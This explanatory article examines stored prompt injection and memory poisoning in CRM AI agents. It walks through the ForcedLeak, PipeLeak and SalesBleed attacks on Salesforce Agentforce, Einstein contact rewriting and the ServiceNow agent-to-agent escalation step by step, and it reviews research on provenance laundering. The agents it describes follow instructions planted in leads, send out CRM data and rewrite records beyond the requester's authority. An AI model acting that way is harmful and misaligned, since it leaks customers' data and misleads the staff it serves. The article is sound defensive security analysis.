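# Memory poisoning in CRM agents: how writable records and reused transcripts let injected text persist

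## How a CRM agent assembles its context and what it leaves behind

Customer relationship management (CRM) software stores a company's records of the people and firms it sells to. Companies now connect it to AI agents, which are language models that can call tools to search, read and change the records and to send messages. Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content into what such an agent keeps and consults in later sessions. CRM systems are exposed to it because much of their text comes from outside the company, through web forms, emails and phone calls, and because the agent that reads the records may also have permission to change them.

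Whether planted text lasts depends on two things: what the model receives each time it runs, and what remains after it has finished.

### What a CRM holds

A CRM record is a stored entry made up of named fields. A lead is an unvetted potential customer who has shown interest. An account is a customer company, a contact is a person who works there, and an opportunity is a sale still under discussion. A case holds a customer's question or complaint. Some fields accept only a date, an amount or a choice from a list, while others, such as descriptions and comments, accept any text.

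Much of the data in a CRM is conversation. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents work in two test CRMs filled with synthetic records. The team works at Salesforce, a large CRM vendor, and followed the layout of the company's own products. In the test CRM for a firm that sells to other businesses, emails, chat transcripts and call transcripts make up 9,777 of the 29,101 records, about a third. The share is almost the same in the larger consumer version (18,309 of 54,569). Because the records are synthetic, the proportion is only a rough guide to what a working company has on file, though two thirds of the sales professionals who tried the business version rated its data as realistic or better.

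### How an agent serves one request

A hypothetical equipment supplier takes enquiries through a form on its website. A buyer enters a name, a company and a phone number, and writes in the comments box that the supplier's finance department has already approved the company for 60-day credit, which would let it pay 60 days after delivery. Finance has given no such approval. The website creates a lead from the form and copies the comment into the lead's description field.

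The next morning a sales representative asks the agent for a briefing before phoning the buyer. The work then runs roughly as follows.

1. The request arrives as text. The software around the model puts it together with the agent's standing instructions.
2. The agent retrieves records. Retrieval means selecting stored text and placing it in the context, which is all the text the model receives for one step. The selection can use a database query (every lead from this company) or a similarity search, which ranks stored passages by how close they come in meaning to the request.
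3. The model reads the lead, comment included, together with everything else in the context.
4. If it needs more, the model names a tool to call, for instance a lookup of earlier orders. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text.
5. The agent replies with its briefing.
6. Where the task requires it, the agent changes a record. After the phone call the representative asks it to open an account for the buyer and to log what matters for the sale. The agent writes a note on the account, and the note mentions approved 60-day credit.

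The order of the last two steps varies. A write is a tool call like any other, so it often comes before the reply.

Huang and colleagues' agents could look up records with a structured query language or a keyword search, but could not change them. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), also from Salesforce, includes tools that write. It has 555 tasks in nine business areas, and its reference agent can go through up to ten rounds of reasoning and tool use before each visible reply. In one customer-support example, the agent looks up a customer with an urgent billing problem, classifies the problem, searches the company's help articles, and creates a new case because none of the articles resolves the problem. Only the last action changes the CRM, by adding a record that another person or agent will open later.

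### The four parts of the context

A turn is one request together with everything the agent does until it has answered. At turn *t* the context consists of four parts:

*C*ₜ = *S* + *H*ₜ + *D*ₜ + *q*ₜ

The plus sign means joining text to text.

| Part | Contents | In the supplier's case | After the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* | System instructions from the company that runs the agent, with descriptions of the tools | How to brief sales staff; which records the agent may search and change | The software loads the same text again |
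| *H* | The conversation so far, including tool calls and their results | The representative's earlier questions and the agent's answers | Leaves the context, but may survive as a saved transcript |
| *D* | Records retrieved from the store | The lead with the buyer's comment | The records stay in the store, as last changed |
| *q* | The current request | "Brief me before the call" | Survives only as part of *H* |

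A session is one continuous conversation or task, after which the software clears the context. Dividing the context into four parts is a simplification. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 1,400 papers, uses "context" for anything from a plain instruction to an external knowledge base, and includes memory systems and tool use among the ways to fill it. The four parts are enough for a CRM agent because they separate text by where it comes from and how long it stays.

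The updates are simple to write down. Let *a*ₜ stand for what the agent produces and receives during the turn: its tool calls, their results and its reply. Let *K*ₜ stand for the whole store, of which *D*ₜ is the part that retrieval selected. Then

*H*ₜ₊₁ = *H*ₜ + *q*ₜ + *a*ₜ

*K*ₜ₊₁ = *K*ₜ with the changes in *a*ₜ applied

*D*ₜ₊₁ = the records that retrieval selects from *K*ₜ₊₁ for the request *q*ₜ₊₁

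Every turn therefore lengthens the history. If the agent writes during a turn, it also changes the store, which changes what *D* can contain from then on, in this session or any other. A turn without an explicit write can still end up in the store, because a CRM may save the conversation itself. Chat and call transcripts are ordinary record types in the Salesforce layout that Huang and colleagues used.

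A logged run from Banerjee and colleagues shows both updates. A simulated bank customer asks to move $1,000 out of an account. The agent looks up the balance, finds $180, and calls a validation tool, which rejects the transfer for insufficient funds. The agent tells the customer. The history has now grown by a request, two tool calls with their results, and a reply, while the store has not changed. The customer then writes that they meant $50, which the agent can interpret only because the first exchange is still in *H*. The agent validates the new amount and executes the transfer, and the store now shows a balance of $130. Any later session that looks up this account will retrieve $130, whether or not anyone has kept the conversation.

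Banerjee and colleagues' formal description of the benchmark likewise includes a changeable CRM state and an accumulated log of dialogue and tool calls. The agent receives only what its tools return, not the whole CRM state, which is the difference between *K* and *D* above. Their test software also resets the CRM to a clean starting state before every trial, which helps make the comparison of models fair. But a company does not reset its CRM between customers, so the published success rates, from 64.32% to 83.60% across sixteen systems, don't measure how agents perform when earlier sessions have left data behind.

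An agent's stored records may not match what it tells the user, even when nobody is attacking it, so staff cannot check the records by reading its replies. In another of the logged runs, an agent handled a $15.50 purchase correctly and credited 155 loyalty points. When the customer pressed for details that the tools had not returned, the agent wrongly said that its earlier result was fabricated. Some turns later it ran the entire checkout again, which left the account with 310 points. The checks on the agent's actions, their order and its replies all passed, and only a comparison with the stored balance exposed the error. Across the four systems for which Banerjee and colleagues made the comparison, grading by the reply alone overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points.

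Two of the four parts can preserve text added during a session after it ends. The store, which is the writable record, keeps whatever the agent wrote. The history becomes a reused transcript if somebody saves it and a later session loads all or part of it. An outsider can contribute text to both.

### Why a model may take data for instructions

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text in the context that makes the model follow someone other than its operator or user. Databases have long had a similar problem, where an attacker types a fragment of a command into a form field and the database runs it. Parameterised queries solve this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database cannot execute the input.

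Language models offer no such separation, as David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it. Nothing at that level marks one token as a command and another as data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind databases got.

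*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers label the parts of a model's context. System instructions, user messages, earlier dialogue and retrieved content reach the model as one continuous stream, with markers that assign each stretch a role. The roles are supposed to carry different authority. System instructions outrank the user's messages, and text that a tool returns should inform the model but never command it. But the markers are themselves only tokens, and a model has to learn to follow them. When the researchers trained classifiers on the internal states of several models, they found that the style of a passage affected how the model represented the speaker more than the marker did.

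An earlier experiment put numbers on the difficulty. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, took a short question with a one-word answer and placed it once among the instructions and once inside the data that the model was supposed to process. One item asked the model to judge the tone of a paragraph about a product launch, into which the researchers had slipped a request for the name for a group of crows. Their separation score is

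separation = (questions answered among the instructions but not in the data) ÷ (questions answered among the instructions)

A model that never followed instructions in its data would score 100%. On 9,160 test items, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. None had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data. The larger or newer model in a family tended to score lower, possibly because it could handle both the assigned task and the one in the data at once.

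These figures need careful reading because the models are old and the tests put the data in the user message, which models learn to obey. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, but the model still answered hundreds of questions it had been explicitly told not to answer. Models can often tell data from instructions, but they did not do so reliably in these tests, and an outsider who can submit text many times can succeed even if the model fails only occasionally.

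The buyer's comment in the supplier's CRM is a different problem because it is a false statement in a field meant for statements, not a command. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still read it as data about the buyer. To treat the comment properly, the agent would have to know that the buyer wrote it and that finance did not, and the text of a description field does not establish either. If the buyer had also added a sentence asking the agent to raise the credit limit, for example, the lead would contain an injection as well. Security researchers call this stored injection when the text stays in a record until an agent reads it. Both kinds of text pass from the form into *K*, then into *D*, and then into the context.

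### The attack surface

The attack surface of a system is every place where an outsider can influence it. For the supplier, it includes the comments box on the website, the sales department's mailbox, the chat window and any phone line whose calls the company transcribes. People could lie in all of these before the agent existed, but now the same text also reaches a model that can use tools. David C describes the result as a confused deputy, a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges can induce to act for them. The possible harm depends on what the tools allow. An agent that can only look up leads might mislead the sales representative, while one that can edit accounts might also alter the record the next person works from.

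The supplier's account notes are also part of this surface, even though buyers have no access to them and only staff and the agent can write there. The agent wrote its note with the lead in its context, so the claim about 60-day credit is now in that field too, under the agent's name and with no mention of the web form it came from.

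## An outsider's text in a record that an agent reads later

Stored injection is prompt injection placed in a record or document that an agent reads later. One person writes the text and another triggers it, sometimes long afterwards. If the buyer in the supplier's case had added an instruction to the comments box, the sales representative would have triggered it the next morning by asking for an ordinary briefing.

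Websites have long had a similar problem, called stored cross-site scripting. An attacker types code into a form field, the site saves it, and the code runs in the browser of anyone who later opens the page. Dataconomy (2025) compared this to ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's AI agents in which the attacker submits a prompt instead of code, and an agent rather than a browser processes it.

### How it differs from related attacks

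An injection typed into a chat window enters the current request, *q*, and stays in the history, *H*, until the session ends. The attacker is also the user, so the agent has the permissions the company gives a visitor. A stored injection comes in with the retrieved records, *D*, during someone else's session. In *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, a Russian news report on a later attack called SalesBleed, Antipov (2026) notes that the agent could consult other records that the employee using it was permitted to see. This gave an outsider without an account some of that employee's access.

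Training-data poisoning happens much earlier than stored injection, when an attacker gets text into the material that a developer uses to train a model. This changes the model itself and can affect every company that uses it, and deleting the text afterwards does not undo the training. Stored injection does not change the model, so deleting the record removes the injected text as long as nobody has copied it elsewhere.

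An attacker can also plant documents in a search corpus, a collection of texts such as help articles that an agent searches for answers. Planting a document that contains instructions is stored injection too, but the attacker must also make it rank high enough in the search for the agent to read it.

Memory poisoning in the strict sense requires the agent itself to store the content it later consults. The account note about 60-day credit qualifies because the agent wrote it, but the buyer's lead does not, because the website created it. Stored injection can lead to memory poisoning, but it can also do harm even without doing so.

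### Persistence without write access

Planted text can reach an agent repeatedly even if the agent cannot change any records, because the store, *K*, outlasts the session. Unless somebody edits or deletes the lead, any later request that selects it puts the text back into *D*. In SalesBleed, Antipov describes a malicious record that stayed in the table of leads, so every new request about it gave the instruction another chance to work. Neither SalesBleed nor the other two attacks on Salesforce described below required the agent to change a CRM record.

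Repetition helps the attacker because a model does not respond in the same way every time. Suppose that an agent follows a planted instruction with probability *r* each time it reads it, and that the readings are independent. The probability that it follows the instruction at least once in *n* readings is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If *r* is, for illustration, 5%, then *P* is 5% after one reading and 64% after twenty. The real figure after twenty would probably be lower, because repeated readings of the same text by the same model are not fully independent. However, an outsider could submit several leads with different wording.

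### Instructions and false statements

The comments box can contain two kinds of hostile content. One is an instruction, which does harm if the agent carries it out, for example by looking up other customers' accounts and sending the details to an outside address. The other is a false statement, such as the buyer's claim about approved credit, which does harm if the agent or a person relies on it.

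They also call for different kinds of detection. A reader can tell from the text alone that an order to search other customers' accounts is out of place in an enquiry form. The credit claim looks normal because honest buyers with approved credit would write the same thing, so a reader can tell that it is false only by checking the finance department's records.

Malicious instructions are hard to sort out because honest customers also fill CRM records with instructions, such as requests for a call after Tuesday, a price list, or the cancellation of an order. Handling these requests is much of the agent's job, so a rule against ever acting on the text of a record would make it far less useful. The agent has to judge whether the person who wrote the text is entitled to what it requests. For example, a buyer may ask for a price list but not for another company's order history.

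ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed all used planted instructions, which researchers can show to have worked when data reaches an address they control. A false statement that an agent acts on leaves no such trace, since a credit given to a customer by mistake looks much like any other clerical error.

### How a routine request finds the planted record

A planted record has no effect until retrieval selects it, and how easily that happens depends on the method of retrieval.

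A database query selects records by the values in their fields. A request to review new leads becomes, roughly, a query for every lead whose status is "new" and whose creation date is yesterday or later. The CRM normally fills in both fields when the form arrives, so the planted lead matches the query regardless of what the attacker typed in the comments box. The attacker does not need to know how the sales staff word their requests.

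Similarity search depends on the wording. The software turns the request and each stored passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A common way to compare the vector **u** of a request with the vector **v** of a passage is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**u** · **v**) ÷ (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

The agent then receives the *k* highest-scoring passages, where *k* is usually small. A planted passage reaches the agent only if it ranks among them for the specific question being asked.

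Suppose the supplier's website brings in 40 leads overnight. A query for new leads returns all 40, including the planted one. A similarity search for the five leads closest to a question about cold-storage equipment returns the planted lead only if it outscores at least 35 of the other 39. The attacker would have to guess the question's subject and write text to match it, and text written for one question may rank poorly for the next.

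A database query returns only the records that match it, so the morning query stops selecting the lead once it is no longer new. The agent retrieves it again when someone asks about that buyer by name or when a query covers older leads.

The reported triggers are all routine requests. In an earlier demonstration by the security company Zenity on Salesforce Einstein, covered in The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, a sales representative asks for their latest cases. In PipeLeak and SalesBleed, an employee asks the agent to process a lead. The tools also suggest that the agents retrieve records from a database. The agent in PipeLeak used a function called GetLeadsInformation, and the one in SalesBleed had a tool called Query Records.

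### Three attacks on Agentforce

Between September 2025 and September 2026, three security companies published attacks on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. The attacks begin with a public form for sales enquiries. Salesforce's standard feature for such forms, Web-to-Lead, copies what a visitor types on a company's website into the CRM as a lead, and the visitor does not need a Salesforce account. The description field accepts up to 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). That is about 7,000 English words, far more than an enquiry needs.

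Noma Security found ForcedLeak and reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for software flaws.

1. The attacker submits a lead with instructions hidden in the description field.
2. An employee asks the agent to deal with the lead.
3. The agent follows the employee's request and the hidden instructions together.
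4. It searches the CRM for the data that the instructions name.
5. Its output carries the data to a web domain that the attacker controls.

The last step worked because Salesforce still trusted a domain whose registration had expired and that someone else could therefore take over. Only companies that had switched on Web-to-Lead were exposed (Paganini, 2025, *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*). Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July, according to ThaiCERT. Salesforce then secured the domain again and began to enforce Trusted URLs, a list of approved web addresses, on its agents' output (Infosecurity Magazine, *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*).

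Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma, told The Hacker News that agents have a "fundamentally different and expanded attack surface" compared with systems that only answer prompts. Noma sells AI security products and has an interest in the claim, but ForcedLeak supports it. An attacker used to need a flaw in the form's software, or an employee who could be fooled, to steal data through a public lead form. With an agent reading the leads, a paragraph of ordinary language was enough to start a search of the CRM.

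PipeLeak, an attack on a Salesforce agent demonstrated by Capsule Security, became public in April 2026. The attacker submits a lead containing instructions through a public form. When an employee asks the agent to review the lead, the agent carries out the instructions as if they were part of the task. In Capsule's demonstration, described in an article on longform.social, the agent retrieved CRM data and emailed it out. The researchers also showed that one submitted form could extract lead records in bulk. They found no cap on the volume, according to Claw Times, a site that summarised the coverage. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents dated 15 April, also covers a flaw that Capsule found in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which involved public forms too. The entry's machine-written summary refers to "incidents", but the longform.social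 article describes only a demonstration by researchers.

Salesforce had not issued a public advisory for PipeLeak when Capsule disclosed it. A spokesperson later said the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents now ask for human confirmation by default before taking email actions.

SalesBleed, which Zenity published on 24 September 2026, combined three weaknesses. The first again let data leave through a web address. The planted lead made the agent collect data from the lead and account tables and put it in an image's address. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the data to the attacker's server. Trusted URLs should have removed the address, but a flaw in the check let it through. Antipov reports that Agentforce could tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content, even though the data had already gone. *Vulnerabilities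 in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes this route as DNS-based, meaning that it relied on the lookup a computer makes to find the server behind a web address.

The second weakness caused the same leak in Slack, a workplace messaging service that automatically loads links to show a preview. The third let the agent reply in Slack discussions without asking for confirmation or clearly showing who had initiated the message. An outsider could use this to make a company's agent send its employees phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or other secrets.

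Zenity's demonstration extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. The same attack could have extracted anything the agent's query tool could access, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts. Poireault calls the attack "zero-click", meaning nobody has to click on a link. In Antipov's account, an employee still has to ask the agent to process the lead, which is a normal part of the job.

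Zenity notified Salesforce on 1 June 2026. Poireault writes that Salesforce repaired the address check on 18 August, while Antipov writes that the fix was confirmed on 19 August. Salesforce may have finished the repair one day and Zenity confirmed it the next. Tests on 20 August covered the attribution of Slack messages, and by 21 September Zenity had confirmed the fix for the whole chain. Risky actions in Slack now require the user's confirmation by default. Antipov and Poireault describe Zenity's demonstration but mention no use of SalesBleed by real attackers.

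| | ForcedLeak | PipeLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by | Noma Security | Capsule Security | Zenity |
| Entry point | Web-to-Lead form | Public lead form | Web-to-Lead form |
| Trigger | Employee asks the agent to deal with the lead | Employee asks the agent to review the lead | Employee asks the agent to process the new lead |
| Data reached | CRM data, including leads | Lead records in bulk | Leads and accounts; potentially anything the query tool can reach |
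| Exit route | Web request to an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted | Email from the agent | Web request for an image; link preview in Slack |
| Reported to Salesforce | 28 July 2025 | No date in the coverage | 1 June 2026 |
| Made public | September 2025 | 15 April 2026 | 24 September 2026 |
| Fix | Trusted URLs enforced on agent output; domain secured | Confirmation before email actions; "specific scenario" remediated | Address check repaired on 18 or 19 August; confirmation and clear attribution in Slack |

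### What the fixes closed

Salesforce has fixed all three flaws, but Zenity's researchers argue that they still matter because the conditions behind SalesBleed are not specific to Agentforce. In Poireault's summary, an agent is exposed if it reads records from untrusted outsiders, can show links or images to its users, and has tools that reach sensitive data. Salesforce's fixes mostly address links, images, and the agent's other ways of sending information out.

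ForcedLeak is the clearest example of a fix that stops data from leaving but doesn't stop the injection. Salesforce told Salesforce Ben, a news site for the company's users, that its patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs". According to the security company PromptArmor, when the Salesforce web app displays an agent's response, it replaces every address that is not on the trusted list with a placeholder. By then the model has already read the record, followed the instruction and fetched the data, so the patch blocks the fifth step of the attack but not the first four. The precautions that Salesforce Ben listed include checks on incoming text, such as screening for prompt injection in every field that outsiders can fill, but these are recommendations and not part of the patch that Salesforce described.

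A list of trusted web addresses doesn't restrict an agent's emails, and Claw Times reports that Capsule found PipeLeak still worked after the ForcedLeak patch. Salesforce responded by requiring a person to approve email actions. SalesBleed then bypassed the address check itself and also used Slack. Salesforce fixed the check and required approval for Slack actions too.

None of the fixes Salesforce has described stops an agent from following instructions in a record. Two later reports suggest that this behaviour persisted. Capsule published PipeLeak about seven months after ForcedLeak became public, and Zenity reported SalesBleed about six weeks after that. In both cases, an agent still followed instructions that an outsider had typed into a lead form.

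Salesforce may have made other changes without announcing them, such as training or instructing its models to be more resistant to injected text. Its statement on PipeLeak does not explain what "remediated" involved. The published accounts show that some wording worked, which is enough to establish a flaw, but they give no success rates, so they do not show how often an agent would comply or whether compliance has become rarer since 2025.

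Blocking every route by which an agent can send data out of the company is a sensible response if, as David C argued, prompt injection may never have a complete fix. It keeps the data from an attacker even when the agent obeys a planted instruction. But the company has to find all of these routes, including any that a new tool or messaging service adds, because an attacker needs only one. An agent that follows a planted instruction can also mislead the employee it is working for without sending anything outside.

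None of these fixes would stop the buyer's claim about 60-day credit, because it contains no web address and no request to search other accounts or send a message. The agent only has to repeat it to the sales representative, whom the buyer wanted to convince.

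## What changes when the agent can modify the records it reads

ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed needed only agents that could read the CRM and send something out. An agent with write access, meaning permission to create or change records, can also corrupt records, copy protected data into a record the attacker can open, and carry planted text into fields that outsiders cannot fill directly. When the agent rewords planted text, the record lists the agent as the author, so the text loses its provenance, the information about who supplied it and which steps it passed through.

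### Changed contact addresses in Salesforce Einstein

Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* describes how an outsider could corrupt a CRM through Einstein, the AI assistant built into Salesforce. Zenity Labs, which later found SalesBleed, demonstrated the attack at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. Einstein comes without tools for changing records, but an administrator can add ready-made ones with two clicks. The researchers assumed that a company had added the tool that updates a customer's contact details.

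Salesforce had designed Einstein to keep record text away from the model. When an employee asked Einstein for a list of records, ordinary code displayed it and the model did not read it. An instruction hidden in a record should therefore have had no effect.

But the result stayed in the conversation. The researchers noticed that Einstein could answer follow-up questions about the records it had just listed, so the model must have received them with the next request. In the notation used earlier, the model did not read the query result during turn *t*, but the result was part of *a*ₜ and so entered the conversation history *H*ₜ₊₁.

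The first tests used harmless text. One planted case contained text giving the user's name as Tom, and Einstein repeated this when asked. Another made Einstein answer a question about the available accounts with two invented names, without querying the CRM. Planted text still worked five turns after it entered the conversation.

The full attack ran as follows.

1. The attacker submits four support cases through a public web form or the company's support mailbox. Salesforce can turn messages from either into records automatically. The instructions take up four cases because the query returns only subject lines, which hold at most 255 characters.
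2. An employee asks Einstein for the open cases. Einstein shows the first three records, but the others enter the history too, so the employee may never see the planted ones.
3. The employee asks what the first case is about. The model now reads the history, including the planted instructions.
4. Einstein looks up the company's contacts and replaces their details with an address of the attacker's choosing.

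In the conference demonstration, according to The Decoder, the new email addresses belonged to a domain the attacker controlled and contained the original addresses in encoded form. This let the attacker see who each message was meant for.

The conversation history containing the instructions disappears when the session ends, but the changed addresses stay in the CRM. An employee who emails a customer a month later would write to the attacker, even if they had never used Einstein.

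It is unclear how long the attack remained possible. Zenity Labs wrote that it still worked and that Salesforce had given no date for a fix. A Salesforce spokesperson told SecurityWeek (*Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*) that the company had fixed "the specific issue" on 11 July 2025, before the conference. The two statements may refer to different dates, or the fix may have covered only one version of the attack. SecurityWeek also reports that the researchers found hundreds of installations they could target through automatically created cases, but it does not report how many of these had given Einstein a tool for changing records.

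### The confused deputy

The person who filled in the web form had no permission to edit contacts, but Einstein did and used it on that person's behalf. This is the confused deputy problem, which David C raised. The term comes from Hardy's story in *The Confused Deputy* about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler that kept statistics about its own use, so the operators let it write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user could not write to that file, but the compiler could, and it overwrote the billing information.

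Hardy traces the accident to the compiler's two sets of permissions, one from the user who ran it and one from its operators. The compiler had no way to specify to the operating system which set to use for a particular file.

*Proof-of-Continuity*, a paper on how authority passes between programs, reduces the problem to four conditions. Let *U* be a user, *D* the deputy, and (*o*, *r*) a privilege, meaning a right *r* over an object *o*. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) speaks of a confused deputy when

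1. *U* does not have (*o*, *r*),
2. *D* has (*o*, *r*),
3. *U* sends *D* a request, and
4. *D* exercises (*o*, *r*) as a consequence.

In the attack on Einstein, *U* is the outsider, *D* is Einstein, and the privilege is the right to change contact details.

An agent is harder to secure than a compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives three reasons: an agent's decisions depend on the prompt and vary from run to run, its authority may come through a chain of people, agents and services, and the hostile request arrives inside a document or message instead of as an explicit command. In the paper's example, a user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message asks for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without adding that the user had only permitted reading. The payment service receives valid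 credentials and pays, because it cannot detect that text in an email triggered the request.

### Restricted text in the attacker's own ticket

In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published a similar attack, tested on ServiceNow's software, which companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. The attack used a feature that lets ServiceNow's AI agents, sold as Now Assist, find one another and pass on tasks.

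The researcher Aaron Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's standard agents where only an administrator could use them. One reads and categorises tickets. The other can read, create and update records in any table that ServiceNow groups under "task". He also created a low-privilege user who could file tickets but not read other users' tickets. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

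1. The user files a ticket. Its description asks any agent that reads it to fetch the description of another ticket, one the user has no permission to open, and to copy it into this one. It adds that the agent may look for other agents to help.
2. The administrator gives the first agent a routine task that involves reading the new ticket.
3. The agent treats the request in the ticket as part of its task. It has no tool for updating records, so it enlists the second agent.
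4. The second agent reads the restricted ticket and writes its text into the user's ticket.
5. The user opens their own ticket and reads the restricted text there.

ServiceNow's access rules worked throughout. They kept the user out of the restricted ticket and let the administrator's agents open it because the administrator could. The ticket's text reached the user because an agent moved it somewhere the user was allowed to read. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and, where the system could send email, to email out the contents of records.

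By default, Now Assist agents have the permissions of whoever started them. This is a common precaution against confused deputies. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem as an agent accessing something that the authenticated user who started the task is not allowed to access, for example when an employee asks for everyone's salary and the agent uses its own higher privileges to look it up. An agent limited to that employee's permissions would have to refuse. In Costello's test, however, an administrator with access to both tickets started the task, so the attack falls outside this definition. It does meet the four conditions of *Proof-of-Continuity* if *U* is the person who wrote the ticket. Limiting an agent to the permissions of the employee it serves is therefore not enough when that employee can see more than the people whose text the agent reads.

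ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and it revised its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. Costello told The Hacker News that it "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default settings. Under those settings, the default model supports searching for other agents, agents deployed in the same place automatically join one team, and publishing an agent makes it visible to the others.

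ServiceNow has a point, since administrators can prevent the attack. The attack works only if the tools run without human approval, and a company can require approval for each write or put the powerful agents in a separate team. AppOmni recommends both, along with continuous monitoring, which it sells. But it found that many users and administrators did not know how their agents found one another, so they had little reason to look for these settings.

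The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of deployed agents hosted at MIT, classifies the finding as risk research, not an incident. The same research also uncovered a separate vulnerability in Now Assist and a related component, which ServiceNow patched. CyberScoop reports that the company had no evidence that anyone had exploited that vulnerability before the fix.

Other researchers have used database writes in the same way. A team at General Analysis planted instructions in a database run on Supabase. When a developer's agent read them, it fetched private data and wrote it into a text field that the attacker could see. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes this demonstration and adds that no customer had reported such a leak. The software developer Simon Willison also drew attention to a proof of concept by the security company Cato against Atlassian, which makes ticket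 and project tracking software. In it, an outsider files a support ticket, an employee's agent processes it, and internal data ends up in the outsider's ticket.

Willison (2025) points out that in read-only mode the Supabase agent could no longer pass data to the attacker through the database. He still considered the remaining risk enormous, and Supabase still treated prompt injection as its main concern in that mode. ForcedLeak illustrates this risk because it needed no write access. As Zenity describes, the data left inside the address of an image. A list of trusted web addresses, however, would not catch a write to a ticket, because the data stays on the platform and the attacker reads it there with an ordinary account.

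### When a rewritten claim loses its source

Costello's second agent copied text word for word, so an investigator could find the original by searching for the same words. The supplier's account note is harder to trace because the agent rephrased the buyer's claim about 60-day credit.

According to *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026), a step supports a claim only if it brings in a new observation or a new, validated rule of inference. Passing the claim through a tool or a model does neither, so by this test the note deserves only as much trust as the web form, although it looks more official.

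The supplier has good reason to keep the buyer's comment, since a sales representative may want to read it, but the comment should not decide the buyer's credit terms. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 683 papers, makes the same distinction between permission to store an item and permission for that item to influence a later decision. The role of a piece of information can change each time an agent stores or rewrites it. In the survey's terms, an observation can become evidence, then an instruction, and finally authority to use a tool.

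In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their agent reads outside material, such as a web page or a message, and a model condenses it into a short memory. In a later task, the agent retrieves that memory and may take a risky action, such as a payment. In one example, a web page recommends resuming a workflow, and the memory records this as the user's own practice. The researchers counted a memory as laundered if it presented outside content as the user's history, as support for an established workflow, or as something like a confirmation.

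One test used 96 malicious cases adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, travel and workplace tools. Across the models that wrote memories, between 95.8% and 100% of the memories in these cases were laundered, meaning that they had lost their source. With one small model writing the memories, the rate was 99.0%, but the agent took the unauthorised action in only 8.3% of cases. A company that tested only whether its agent misbehaved would therefore miss most of the laundered memories.

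The loss was also hard to reverse. In another set of cases, the researchers added a filter that looked for signs of outside origin after the model had written its memory. Attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time with or without the filter.

These rates do not carry over directly to commercial CRM agents. Xu and colleagues told the memory-writing model to write a useful memory but did not tell it to keep track of sources. Most of the models were small open ones, and the researchers wrote many of the cases themselves to test a defence they were proposing. The experiment does show that models readily drop the source when nobody tells them to keep it.

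*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that if the system stores a memory without data about its source and how it was changed, a reviewer can examine only its surface content. The credit note looks ordinary, so a later check would find little reason to question it. Software could attach a trust label to the buyer's comment and copy that label to the note, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that labels can be lost when models paraphrase and combine their inputs.

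Deleting the lead would not help either, because the note is a separate record. To correct both, the supplier would have to know the note came from the lead.

### From one reachable field to four

After one agent writes a claim into a note, other agents may pass it on. Suppose the supplier uses three agents. The first opens accounts and copies what matters from the lead description into an account note. The second reads that note when resolving support cases and records the reason for each decision. The third turns resolved cases into help articles. Outsiders can write only in the lead description.

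The buyer later complains about a late-payment fee. The support agent finds 60-day credit terms in the account note, cancels the fee and gives those terms as the reason. The third agent reads the resolution and drafts a help article giving new business customers 60 days to pay, which the supplier has never offered.

In a graph of this arrangement, each field is a point and each copying task is an arrow:

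lead description → account note → case resolution → help article

Let *W* be the set of fields that outsiders can write in, and let *R* be the set of fields that their text can reach. *R* consists of the fields in *W* and every field that a chain of arrows leads to from them. Here *W* has one member and *R* has four.

| Arrows in place | Fields an outsider's text can reach | Number |
|---|---|---|
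| None | Lead description | 1 |
| All three | Lead description, account note, case resolution, help article | 4 |
| All except lead → note | Lead description | 1 |
| All except note → resolution | Lead description, account note | 2 |
| All except resolution → article | Lead description, account note, case resolution | 3 |

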